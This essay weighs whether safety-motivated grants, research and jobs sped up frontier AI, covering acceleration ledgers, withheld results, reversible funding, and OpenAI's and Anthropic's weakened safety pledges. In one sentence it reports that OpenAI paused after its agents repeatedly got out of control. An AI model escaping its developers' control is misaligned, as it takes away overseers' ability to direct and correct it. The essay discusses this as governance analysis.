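Suppose that AI would become nearly dangerous in month 48 and dangerous in month 54. With an early push, it becomes nearly dangerous in month 36, but fewer chips exist by then, so it doesn't become dangerous until month 48. The push replaces 12 ordinary months with 6 extra months of nearly dangerous systems. It is worthwhile if each extra month is more than twice as valuable as an ordinary one.

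This argument depends on a bottleneck that keeps progress slow after the early push. Most people who make it are thinking of the chip supply, but a successful product may lead companies to build more chips. If the final stage then takes six months, as it would have without the push, AI becomes dangerous in month 42, which is 12 months earlier, with no slower final stage to make up for the lost time.

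Ngo thinks the chip bottleneck has proved weak. He cites figures showing that AI investment made up 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. One defender of early acceleration replies that the rush to build chips would have come whenever the race began, and would have been even steeper if it had come later. That could be true, but, as Ngo complains, we can always imagine a history worse than the real one.

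The safety researchers who used this argument to defend work on their own part of AI each assumed that something else would limit progress. Ngo says Sam Altman told him that faster progress on methods would reduce the chip overhang. Ngo was shocked to learn later that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the overhang.

Automated AI research weakens the argument further. If AI systems can improve AI, each improvement speeds up the next. Some safety researchers, including Christiano, take seriously a software-only singularity, in which this loop produces explosive progress without more chips. The loop would still run more slowly on fewer chips, as one defender points out, but the gain may be small. If the final stage takes two months with the push and one month without it, the push gives up 12 ordinary months to gain one month with nearly dangerous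 systems.

Christiano reportedly thinks automated research is roughly neutral for his argument, because AI would speed up safety work as well. Ngo doesn't expect a software-only singularity, but he argues that people who do can't also rely on chips to slow AI progress.

Marks disagrees with Ngo about a lot, but he too finds the overhang arguments bad or half-baked in retrospect. Anyone who wants to count acceleration as a benefit should at least be able to name the bottleneck and explain why their project won't help remove it. If they can't, they should count the acceleration as a harm.

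### Keeping an acceleration ledger

One commenter under *What just happened?* thanked Ngo for his account but asked for someone to do the tally with "numbers instead of just vibes". A funder or research team could start by keeping a record of how much each of its own projects might speed up AI.

The first entry should come before the project starts. Christiano published his defence of RLHF about two months after ChatGPT's launch, and Ngo complains that the original version didn't even mention ChatGPT. A 2017 record that included an estimate of public excitement would have made ChatGPT hard to leave out, even if the estimate had been badly wrong.

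The team should estimate the speedup from each channel as a range of months, then subtract the part that others would have caused anyway. It should do the same for the benefits. One of Ngo's commenters likens it to accounting fraud when people take full credit for the good they do but excuse the harm by saying that someone else would have caused it. A critic of Christiano similarly argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, they would also have supplied its benefits. Christiano answered that doing something sooner still matters, which is right, but this applies to the harm too.

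The ledger should also list the evidence that would change each estimate, for the yearly review to check. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50 percent when he read that it had reached 100 million users. Christiano admits that he expected methods such as debate to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. If he had written that expectation down, reviewers in 2019 or 2020 could have asked whether human feedback was still worth developing early.

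Suppose a team of six wants $5 million to develop and publish a way to train AI on tasks whose results are hard for people to grade. Better grading might help people supervise advanced AI, but Ngo thinks grading may also be the next big bottleneck on capabilities. The figures in this ledger are invented.

| Channel | Months of acceleration if nobody else would do it | Share others would supply | Net months | Evidence that would change the entry |
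|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money: $5 million, mostly for computing power | 0.01–0.05 | 80–90% | 0.001–0.01 | Every other funder turns the team down |
| People: six researchers | 0.05–0.2 | 50–80% | 0.01–0.1 | Members leave to build commercial models |
| Ideas: a published training method | 0.1–1 | 50–90% | 0.01–0.5 | Another group publishes the same method first |
| Competition: rivals copy the work | 0–0.5 | 60–90% | 0–0.2 | A lab starts a large project in response |
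| Excitement: a striking demonstration | 0–0.1 | 50–90% | 0–0.05 | The method becomes a selling point for a product |
| Total | | | 0.02–0.86 | |

The lowest net figure in each row combines the smallest acceleration with the largest replaceable share, and the highest combines the largest acceleration with the smallest replaceable share. The total runs from less than a day to almost four weeks. The upper end looks high next to Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks for ChatGPT, so the team should ask whether one training method could matter that much. More than half of that upper figure comes from publishing the method, so the team would learn most by finding out how close other groups are to the same idea.

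If every project kept a ledger of the acceleration it caused, the totals might add up to more than the acceleration that took place. For example, when a company needs both of its founders, each can correctly say that the company wouldn't exist without them. A ledger is useful for deciding whether to go ahead with a project, but not for dividing up the blame for what has already happened.

Weighing the total against the project's benefits also requires an estimate of how much risk each lost month adds, which is even less certain than the total. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage of AI development to about 36 percent of what it would have been. If that effect is spread evenly over the year, losing a month raises the later danger by about 9 percent. If the risk of catastrophe would otherwise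 be 10 percent, a lost month adds about 0.85 percentage points, more than twenty times the 0.04 in the earlier donor example. At that rate, the upper end of the sample ledger would add about 0.7 points.

Lost months probably shouldn't all count equally. In the model, the value of safety research depends on how capable AI already is, and Christiano would expect a month lost in 2018 to matter much less than one lost close to dangerous AI. A lab also can't easily make up for lost time by giving safety more computing power. The model assumes that half of safety learning needs no computing power of its own, while the rest grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power. Quadrupling that share therefore makes learning only 1.5 times as fast.

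Researchers have made less progress in measuring how much safety work speeds up AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) includes a variant of its model in which extra computing power for safety also speeds up capabilities, but the spillover value it uses, 0.2, is an assumption. The Safetywashing project collected data and found that scores on about half of the safety tests it examined correlated closely with models' general capabilities. But a test's scores can correlate with capabilities even if the research behind the test didn't speed them up. For now, teams have to make their own estimates.

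### Withholding results

If the team in the example kept its method private, the upper end of its ledger would fall from 0.86 months to 0.36 months, or about 11 days. MIRI decided to keep its research private by default because it worried about speeding up capabilities, and Ngo understands that Janus held back on chain-of-thought prompting for the same reason.

It's unclear how much time holding work back gains. One researcher pressed EleutherAI, a group that released open language models, not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting. The researcher now doubts that this made a difference and isn't sure they would do it again. Anthropic reportedly had a usable chatbot before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and held it back for fear of speeding up the race. That could have gained at most the time between Anthropic's chatbot becoming usable and ChatGPT's launch.

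Withholding work also has drawbacks. One commenter thinks that if Anthropic had launched first, ordinary people might now use Claude instead of ChatGPT, and Anthropic would have much more public influence. Marks argues that secrecy holds back science, since other researchers can't check or build on work they haven't seen. He publishes less than he used to. Some of his work reveals details of how Anthropic trains its models, and some would help competitors commercially, so he would have to argue with colleagues to publish it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab is keeping a result private for safety or for profit.

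Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, says that people get "~zero credit for steps not taken". At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed how to make language models more capable by letting them write out their thoughts and giving them software for taking actions. The group wrote none of this up and went back to theory. Kulveit thinks the group might have become larger and more famous if it had pursued these ideas. In fact, it struggled for years to keep staff and raise money, though its funding has grown since the start of 2026.

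Even restraint at a large lab can go unnoticed. Ngo accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve as they grow. He withdrew the claim after readers told him that OpenAI had held it back for about six months.

It is hard to give credit for restraint, because anyone can claim to have kept a dangerous idea quiet. One commenter suggested publishing a hash of the idea, a short code that doesn't reveal the text but can later prove it existed by a certain date. Another had considered this and decided it was too much work, because showing that an idea was any good takes careful writing and perhaps experiments. Coming up with an idea may also be a small part of the difficulty of making it work.

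A confidential ledger entry would take less effort. A researcher could describe a withheld idea to a funder in a page or two, and the funder could check each year whether anyone else had published it. If another group took more than a year to find it, as seems to have happened with chain-of-thought prompting, the funder would have a reason to reward the researcher. If most withheld ideas turned up elsewhere within a few weeks, researchers might as well publish them.

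## Support that can be withdrawn and promises that cannot

A funder who keeps an acceleration ledger may discover in the second year that a project is doing more harm than good. This discovery helps only if the funder can still prevent some of the harm.

Economists studying environmental planning worked out what the ability to change course is worth when some choices can't be reversed (Arrow and Fisher, 1974, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*; Henry, 1974, *Investment decisions under uncertainty*). Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who wait can still build the road later, but once they build it, they can't get the forests back, even if they then learn how much people valued them. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their average will choose the irreversible option too often,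 even if they don't mind risk.

The extra value of keeping a choice open is called option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as a difference, which in words is:

*option value = average result of choosing after learning − best average result of choosing now*

Option value is never negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore what they learn. The OECD's three conditions for option value are uncertainty, a decision that is hard to undo, and a chance to learn more.

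Suppose a bet on a lab is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 12 units of harm. On average it does 1 unit of harm, so a donor who cannot withdraw should refuse. But if the donor can tell early which case they are in, and can stop a bad bet after 2 units of harm, the bet does 4 units of good on average. Without the ability to stop, the donor would do best to refuse and get 0, so that ability is worth 4 units.

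| What the donor can do | Good case | Bad case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the bet through | +10 | −12 | −1 |
| Always notice the bad case and stop at a loss of 2 | +10 | −2 | +4 |
| Always notice, but 7 units of harm are permanent | +10 | −7 | +1.5 |
| Notice half the time, and 7 units are permanent | +10 | −9.5 | +0.25 |

In the last row, the bad case averages −9.5 because the donor stops half the time at −7 and otherwise suffers the full −12. With 7 units of permanent harm, a donor who notices fewer than 40 percent of bad cases should stay out. If the donor in the last row also mistakes one good bet in ten for a bad one, and gets nothing from it after stopping, the overall average falls to −0.25.

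In Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives with time whether or not anyone builds. But a donor who waits may learn much less, because it is hard to find out how a lab's managers behave without working with them. Refusing can also be irreversible, since a lab that wants a new director this year may have no vacancy next year. Option value therefore favors support that the donor can end, though it doesn't always favor waiting.

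### What a supporter can take back

A reversible commitment is support whose effects largely end when the supporter withdraws it. Yearly payments come closest to this because the donor can stop before the next one, though the lab keeps whatever it built with the money already paid.

Selling shares in an AI lab does not fully undo the investment. The sale takes no money out of the company, and the next owner may care less about safety. When FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares, for example, Anthropic kept the money FTX had invested.

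Once a company no longer needs its first backers, nobody can undo its founding. According to Zvi, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand when it filed for its share sale. Even if every investor in its $124 million first round had regretted investing by then, Anthropic could have afforded just as much computing power.

Published research is permanent too, and trained staff take their skills to their next employer. A donor can publicly withdraw its approval, which may put off future recruits. But engineers who joined because of that approval will by then have colleagues they like and shares they want to keep, so most will probably stay.

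These permanent effects tend to come early. A lab's founding, first hires and first endorsements happen before a donor has learned much about how it behaves. The effects of a small first grant may therefore be harder to undo than those of a much larger grant ten years later.

### Whether the OpenAI grant was reversible

Open Philanthropy limited its commitment to OpenAI to three years and planned a thorough review before any renewal. But the questions it published for that final review were about whether to give more (Open Philanthropy, 2017). It named no event that would lead it to stop the payments early, give up the board seat or say publicly that it no longer thought well of OpenAI.

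The timing was a bigger problem. In 2019, before the final review was due, OpenAI created a for-profit company and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it, 100 times Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year. Withdrawing the grant would have hurt OpenAI most in 2017, when Open Philanthropy had just joined the board. By the time Open Philanthropy had two or three years of experience to judge by, OpenAI could easily do without the money.

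Early money can also have effects that last after it runs out. In a later discussion of the grant, one participant compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract a huge investment. If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, another 30 would raise its chance of at least one success from 63 percent to 73 percent. A donor who stopped paying after a success couldn't undo it.

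A defender of the grant thought this was a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of another AI research company and had seen it raise several rounds of money on a good story and modest results. He thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started without the grant, but would probably have run short of money sooner and so created its for-profit company before 2019. If he is right, the grant delayed OpenAI's becoming commercial, and the grant's permanent effect may even have been good.

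Open Philanthropy could decline to make another grant, but it couldn't undo most of what this one had done.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

Supporters can't take back much of what they give, so they want the promises they get in return to last. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all claim to benefit humanity. That claim is too vague for anyone to show that a company has failed to live up to it. OpenAI's 2018 charter contained a much more specific promise.

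In the charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The promise would typically apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

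OpenAI's promise to assist a rival is unusual for a company, but OpenAI decides when it applies. It has nobody to assist as long as it thinks it is ahead, and if it falls behind, it can say that the rival doesn't share its values or isn't close enough. The charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", so nobody has to settle them until the race is nearly over.

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that don't mention stepping aside (Euronews, 2026). The old promise still has some standing because OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General requires the company to publish the charter, which it describes as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain urged OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the promise and say how it has prepared to keep it.

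OpenAI has also rewritten its mission. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) notes that the statement no longer includes the word "safely". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) dates the largest cut to 2024, when OpenAI reduced the statement to one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity.

The change in corporate form mattered more. Open Philanthropy gave its money to a nonprofit with no shareholders. The for-profit company that OpenAI added in 2019 capped investors' returns so that they couldn't take most of the gains if OpenAI became enormously powerful. The October 2025 restructuring removed that cap. In exchange, the nonprofit received shares that Not For Private Gain valued at close to $200 billion in September 2026.

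The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors through a special class of shares. But its board can give up those shares, and nine of its eleven members also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the restructuring. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

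These protections exist because California law makes the attorney general responsible for supervising charities. The published terms of Open Philanthropy's grant gave the funder no right to object to a change of corporate form. A donor who wants a lab's promise to last should therefore ask whether the lab needs an outsider's consent to change it.

A promise can also become weaker when it becomes enforceable. In its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary safety policy, OpenAI promises to stop developing a model that reaches "critical" capabilities until it has adequate safeguards. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to comply with Californian and European law. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI faces penalties in California if it breaks this second framework, but the framework doesn't include the promise to stop.

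### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this pledge with much narrower ones.

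Its main reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation hadn't arisen yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that its thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade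 other companies and governments to act.

Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which had reported that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Governments had meanwhile become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

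These are serious reasons, and a promise that can't be kept doesn't protect anyone. But Anthropic also wrote that it had recognised from the start that it might be unable to meet some of the later requirements alone, and had hoped governments would be ready to help by then. So the pledge always depended on government help, and supporters who took it as unconditional were relying on something Anthropic itself doubted it could do alone.

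Anthropic had also been changing the policy for some time. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, not an employee stealing it. That may be right, but Anthropic itself set the standard, judged whether it had met it and decided when to change it.

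The new policy still includes some promises to delay, which apply to a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that is helping to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. In both cases, Anthropic would lose relatively little by waiting. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause. It also publishes regular risk reports, which outside experts must review once its models reach that level of capability.

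Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything.

Yet both companies have since paused some of their work. Anthropic delayed training a new frontier model for more than a month to improve security, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that its September pause had "a real competitive cost". These pauses count against the view that labs will never slow down. However, Anthropic paused to protect its models and trade secrets from theft, which it has good commercial reasons to do anyway. OpenAI paused after its agents repeatedly got out of control, when carrying on might also have been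 expensive.

A harder case would be a pause that benefits only outsiders. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says she expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, similarly advises investors to check whether the authority to pause a release would remain if the company missed a revenue target. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its mission, but according to Zvi, the founders and employees together can overrule it.

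### Conditions to set in advance

A funder can make a bet more reversible by paying in stages. Instead of $10 million a year for three years, it could pay $2 million, then $8 million, then $20 million, with a review before each increase. If it stopped after the first payment, the lab would have received $2 million instead of $10 million. Paying in stages doesn't make early approval easier to withdraw, so the funder should also call the first grant a trial and save any praise for later.

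The funder should also write down what would make it leave. A useful exit condition names an event, someone who can see it happen and what the funder will do next. The examples below are for a grant that comes with a board seat, like the one to OpenAI, and rely on hindsight about OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Event | Who can see it | What the funder does |
|---|---|---|
| The lab changes its legal form or raises the limit on investors' returns | Anyone | Stops payments until it has reviewed the new terms |
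| The funder's director learns about a major release from the news | The director | Asks for a written explanation, and gives up the seat if it happens again |
| The lab weakens a safety rule just before it would have to follow it | Anyone who compares the versions | Publishes its objections and, if the lab's reasons are poor, withdraws its endorsement |
| The funder can't name one decision it has changed in two years | The funder | Doesn't renew |

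Nobody could have foreseen all of this in 2017. But the first condition would have been easy to write, because a nonprofit that needs very expensive computers has an obvious reason to look for investors. Publishing the conditions would also make them harder for the funder to ignore once its staff have made friends at the lab.

Labs can also set public tests in advance, and Anthropic's experience with biology suggests they should decide then what to do if a result is unclear. OpenAI said in its Preparedness Framework that it would update the framework before any model reached critical capabilities. By September 2026 OpenAI had declared that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities but hadn't yet updated the framework, according to Not For Private Gain. It was therefore choosing safeguards for a model it had already built.

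In November OpenAI proposed that labs agree on thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To cross the first threshold, a lab would have to show that it could still monitor its models. OpenAI has begun publishing its own perplexity figures. Perplexity is useful because every lab can report it, but it doesn't directly measure whether a model is dangerous or whether people can control it.

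Another proposal is for several labs to let an independent body run the tests. The body could improve its measurements as the science advanced, but it couldn't weaken the threshold without public notice and the agreement of every lab that had signed. That would stop a company from quietly rewriting its own test, though it wouldn't bind labs that refused to sign.

A lab could also say what would make it shut down. One writer argues that a frontier company should close now and announce that its technology is too dangerous to build, because governments would find that hard to ignore. The writer asks people who think closing would be right only in the future to say under what conditions, and why anyone should expect the company to follow through. The usual objection to closing is that the most careful lab would stop doing safety research. The writer proposes that the lab instead stop building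 more powerful models and spend everything it has left on safety research and coordination.

Anthropic's $131 billion would pay for more than a century of safety work at the rate Tallinn estimates the world now spends. But according to Zvi, Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so it would have to settle those contracts first. A lab should write its shutdown conditions while it is young, when it has fewer contracts and fewer staff with valuable shares. It should also keep enough money in reserve to pay its staff while it closes.

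### Whether an easy exit weakens influence

The main objection to exit conditions is that a supporter who can easily leave has less influence. Founders may confide more in people they expect to stay through a bad year, and a founder with several offers can choose the investor who sets no conditions. Arrow and Fisher's model leaves this out because it deals with land, which, unlike a founder, doesn't respond to how committed its owner is.

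Suppose that, in the earlier example, exit conditions lower the chance of the good case from 50 percent. If the donor can always stop at a loss of 2, the bet is worth making until that chance falls to about 17 percent. If 7 units of harm are permanent and the donor notices only half of the bad cases, the bet stops being worthwhile at about 49 percent. Giving up influence for an easy exit therefore makes sense when leaving would undo most of the harm. It makes much less sense for someone helping to found a lab, who should spend more effort on deciding whether to start.

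Being able to leave can also bring influence. OpenAI's staff got their way in 2023 by threatening to go to Microsoft, but they were very hard to replace. If a lab can easily replace a donor's money, the donor gains little by threatening to withhold it, with or without written conditions. The donor's approval is harder to replace, and the lab may be more attentive if it knows exactly what would make the donor publicly withdraw that approval.

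Clear conditions can also make a donor more dependable, because the lab knows that an ordinary disagreement won't end the relationship. Some founders will still refuse them. If a founder won't accept even a condition about changing the lab's legal form, the donor learns something important before paying anything.

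## Rules of conduct as an alternative to estimating consequences

A donor who pays in stages, or a team that keeps an acceleration ledger, still has to estimate whether a project does more good than harm. Richard Ngo thinks the history of the early labs shows that safety-minded people are bad at estimating this. In *What just happened?* he proposes relying on rules of conduct instead.

Ngo uses "pessimization" to mean people's tendency to bring about the opposite of their stated goals. He blames it partly on arguments about marginal benefit, meaning the difference that one more person or grant makes if everyone else carries on as before. These arguments rest on guesses about what others would have done, and people guess in their own favour. For example, some people at DeepMind defended work on language models as safer than the company's usual reliance on reinforcement learning. Safety researchers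 at all three labs then added reinforcement learning to their language models. Ngo takes this as significant evidence that the argument was insincere, though some who made it may have thought that learning from human feedback was a milder form of the reinforcement learning they feared.

One participant in the discussion said Ngo could show that people were rationalising either by showing that any honest accounting would have counted against their projects, or by showing that their arguments were too weak or inconsistent to be sincere. Ngo said he couldn't do the first, because the counterfactuals are so hard to evaluate, and he relies on the second. His criticism is therefore more about the forecasters' sincerity than the accuracy of their forecasts. It would still hold if the early labs turned out to have done good on balance, but it is weaker against someone who openly changes course when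 the evidence goes against them.

Another participant objected to the word "pessimization". Saying that the safety community pessimized alignment naturally implies that alignment would be further along, at today's level of capabilities, if the community had never existed, which the participant doubts. Falling short of the best possible strategy is a less serious criticism, and it would apply to almost everyone.

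### What Ngo proposes

Ngo's first recommendation, to distrust clever arguments about marginal benefit, comes from his comparison with a stock market bubble. An investor who tries to time a bubble also makes it bigger by buying. The 2017 grant to OpenAI shows how estimates of marginal benefit go wrong when they depend on what other people will do. OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, so the $30 million grant looked like about 3 percent of its donations. But Ngo cites a TechCrunch report that only $133 million of the pledged money arrived, which would make the grant more than a fifth of all the charitable funding OpenAI ever received.

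Ngo also advises people to choose as if they were deciding for many others. Like the ten investors in one lab, people who reason alike tend to choose alike, and others may copy them or treat their choice as permission. He adds that underestimating your influence is a worse mistake than overestimating it, because when you underestimate it, your actions matter more than you thought. Someone who followed this advice would be less likely to join a harmful organization to limit its damage, or to justify racing because "we're the good guys".

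The advice is harder to apply when a job suits only a few people. Suppose 100 researchers are thinking of joining a lab's safety team. The ten best suited would each do 2 units of good and the rest would add nothing, but everyone who joins gives up outside work worth 1 unit. If all 100 join, the net result is 20 − 100, or −80. If only the best ten join, it is +10, which is better than if everyone or nobody joined. But if 30 people, including the best ten, believe they are in the top ten and join, the result is −10. Ngo admits that the principle is blunt, especially for people in unusual situations, but would rather they applied it too often than too seldom.

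Who the others are also matters. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the argument that Anthropic should stop because it would want every lab to stop. He replies that some developers intend to continue regardless of what others do, so Anthropic's choice doesn't stand for theirs. That reply works for a lab with reckless rivals, but less well for a researcher whose friends have read the same essays and received the same job offers.

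For complicated decisions, Ngo wants people to publish their cruxes, the beliefs that would change their decision if they turned out to be wrong, and to say publicly when a crux proves false or they replace it with another. He prefers individuals to do this, because nobody in particular has to answer for a group statement. His example is Dario Amodei's apparent early intention that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier of capabilities. If Amodei had discussed it publicly, Anthropic's staff and supporters could have responded when the company changed course. Carlsmith finds some evidence that early investors thought Anthropic had committed to not pushing the frontier. He also notes that the company took costly steps to hold back, and that giving up a sincere reluctance differs from breaking a promise. A dated public statement would have shown which of these happened.

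Finally, Ngo looks for people who have sometimes moved away from money, prestige or power. He doesn't count charitable giving or veganism as evidence of integrity, since Sam Bankman-Fried was publicly devoted to altruism. He gives more weight to people who criticise the powerful when few others will, such as Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI. He gives Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving only some credit for leaving AI companies to work in government, because they exchanged one kind of power for another. Outsiders can easily misjudge such sacrifices, and Ngo did so with OpenAI's scaling-laws paper.

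### Asking a five-year-old

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the answer is simpler. When someone asked Ngo how far people should go to avoid contributing to a harmful trend, and whether they should refuse to use ChatGPT or dismiss superintelligence as hype to help burst the bubble, Wentworth replied, "have you tried asking a five year old?" He meant that people should tell the truth, not hide their views for strategic reasons, not speed up AI capabilities and not found companies that do. He generally opposes conventional morality, but he thinks effective altruists and AI safety people would have done better by following these obvious rules.

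The rules would certainly have produced a different history, because nobody who followed them could have founded OpenAI or Anthropic as a company building frontier models. But judging whether that history would have gone better requires the same guesses about Google, Meta and xAI that Ngo distrusts. The rules are also much clearer for founders than for supporters. A five-year-old could say whether to build something dangerous, but might struggle to judge Jaan Tallinn's plan to buy shares that an indifferent investor would otherwise own.

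### Choosing a convenient rule

People can rationalise with rules too. One participant pointed out that honesty can mean never lying or always giving people an accurate impression of the important facts. A lab employee who never lies but says nothing in public about the lab's failings could meet the first standard but not the second. People who agree that integrity is essential may therefore accuse each other of lacking it. People also disagree about whether there is any duty not to advance AI capabilities.

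Simple moral convictions have sometimes been wrong too. Another commenter noted that Thomas Carlyle coined the term "dismal science" while defending slavery against economists and utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill. In that dispute, the people who reasoned about consequences were right.

The best reply is that a rule is harder to change once a community has settled on it. New evidence about AI arrives constantly, so a person who wants to join a lab can present a convenient change of forecast as an honest response to it. Someone who has spent years telling friends that nobody should build frontier AI loses some standing with them by changing their mind. This is a reason to prefer rules that people adopt before they have anything to gain from breaking them. Even these rules can fail, as Anthropic's pledge to pause did, but everyone could see it happen because the pledge was public.

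A settled rule can also be a bad one. Ngo wants the community to treat any appeal to hard-to-check counterfactuals as rationalisation unless the person making it has shown a lot of integrity. One participant replied that this would demand too much conformity and rule out too many promising strategies. The participant would rather people try their best to predict the effects of their actions, even if some fool themselves. Another commenter thinks anyone worried about self-deception should prefer standard methods that others can check, such as ordinary economics. This counts against Ngo's advice to choose as if deciding for many people, because there is no agreed way to work out whose decisions are linked to one's own.

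### The cost of staying away

Jan Kulveit, whose research group in Prague chose not to publish its ideas for making models more capable, replied that Ngo's examples undermine his advice. Kokotajlo could warn the world as a former OpenAI researcher because he had joined OpenAI. If his judgment had been even better, he might have refused the job, and few people would have heard of him. Kulveit added that this partly applies to Ngo too.

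Ngo accepted that his money and prestige from OpenAI should make readers more sceptical of him and his advice. He thinks most of the value of his time there, and of Kokotajlo's, came from being forced to learn how to deal with adversaries. Neither had planned this, and he thinks most alignment researchers at OpenAI got worse at dealing with adversaries. So joining a lab to become a credible critic is a poor plan, even though it occasionally works.

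Some people have found an audience without working at a lab. A commenter on *What just happened?* named Eliezer Yudkowsky, Gwern and Nate Soares, among others. Another objected that most of them are little known outside the field, and that the public doesn't regard Yudkowsky as a technical expert. Ngo cited Ben Hoffman, an early critic of OpenAI, as evidence for Kulveit's side, because the wider community has hardly noticed him. An independent critic can apparently persuade other safety researchers, but may need a lab affiliation to reach senators.

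Kulveit also doubts that most people can keep turning down money and status. He expects their beliefs to shift until the well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful. Intelligence doesn't protect them, since it only helps them find better excuses. In his experience, people who keep refusing often suppress their other wishes, which he considers unhealthy and bad for original research. He would rather change the incentives than ask for sacrifice.

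Wentworth says he could probably earn ten times as much in a capabilities job, but he doesn't see refusing one as a sacrifice, because he would rather not die. Kulveit knows perhaps tens of people who can think this way without harming themselves. Ngo replied that he is writing mainly for such people, and is content for the group to stay small and leave out those who can't bear the burden. This approach may work for a circle of independent thinkers, but it is less useful to a funder who has to staff dozens of organizations.

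If careful people stay away, less careful people may build AI without them. One commenter wrote that the people building AI need to fear it, and asked what would happen if everyone who feared it quit. A second commenter noticed that this argument also follows Ngo's advice to choose for many people, but reaches the opposite conclusion.

Ngo answers that saying "I care about x-risk" is weak evidence that the concern will guide someone's decisions. The objection also assumes that careful employees change what labs do. Sam Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, thinks the prospect of such influence is currently a weak reason to join a lab. He expects employees to lose influence as AI does more of the research, and says Anthropic already has many capabilities staff who care about safety. His view deserves some weight because it goes against his employer's interest in recruiting.

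### One job offer, judged both ways

Suppose a lab's safety team offers a job to a researcher at an evaluation organization. She would develop better ways to supervise AI agents and earn four times her current pay, much of it in shares.

She could start by forecasting how the job would change catastrophic risk, measured here in percentage points. All the figures are invented. Her research at the lab would remove 0.005 points, but the person the lab would otherwise hire would remove 60 percent as much, so she adds only 0.002. She gives herself a 5 percent chance of changing an important decision, which would remove 0.04 points, for another expected 0.002. Her work would also speed up AI by 0.05 months, or about a day and a half. Each month of speedup adds 0.04 points of risk, so this would add 0.002, but the other hire would cause 60 percent of that anyway, leaving her responsible for 0.0008.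 She would also give up outside work that would remove 0.002 points. Overall, taking the job would reduce risk by 0.0012 points more than staying outside.

This narrow lead disappears if she applies the 60 percent influence discount from the board-seat example. Her 5 percent chance falls to 2 percent, and the two jobs are worth the same.

Under Ngo's rules, she should be suspicious of her case for taking the job, because part of it depends on the lab's next choice being worse than her. If she is choosing a policy for many people, she also has to ask whether she would want every outside evaluator to leave when a lab offers four times the pay. She probably wouldn't, since labs could then hire away the people who check them. She might still endorse a narrower policy, such as moving only for work that requires access to unreleased models, if this job really requires it.

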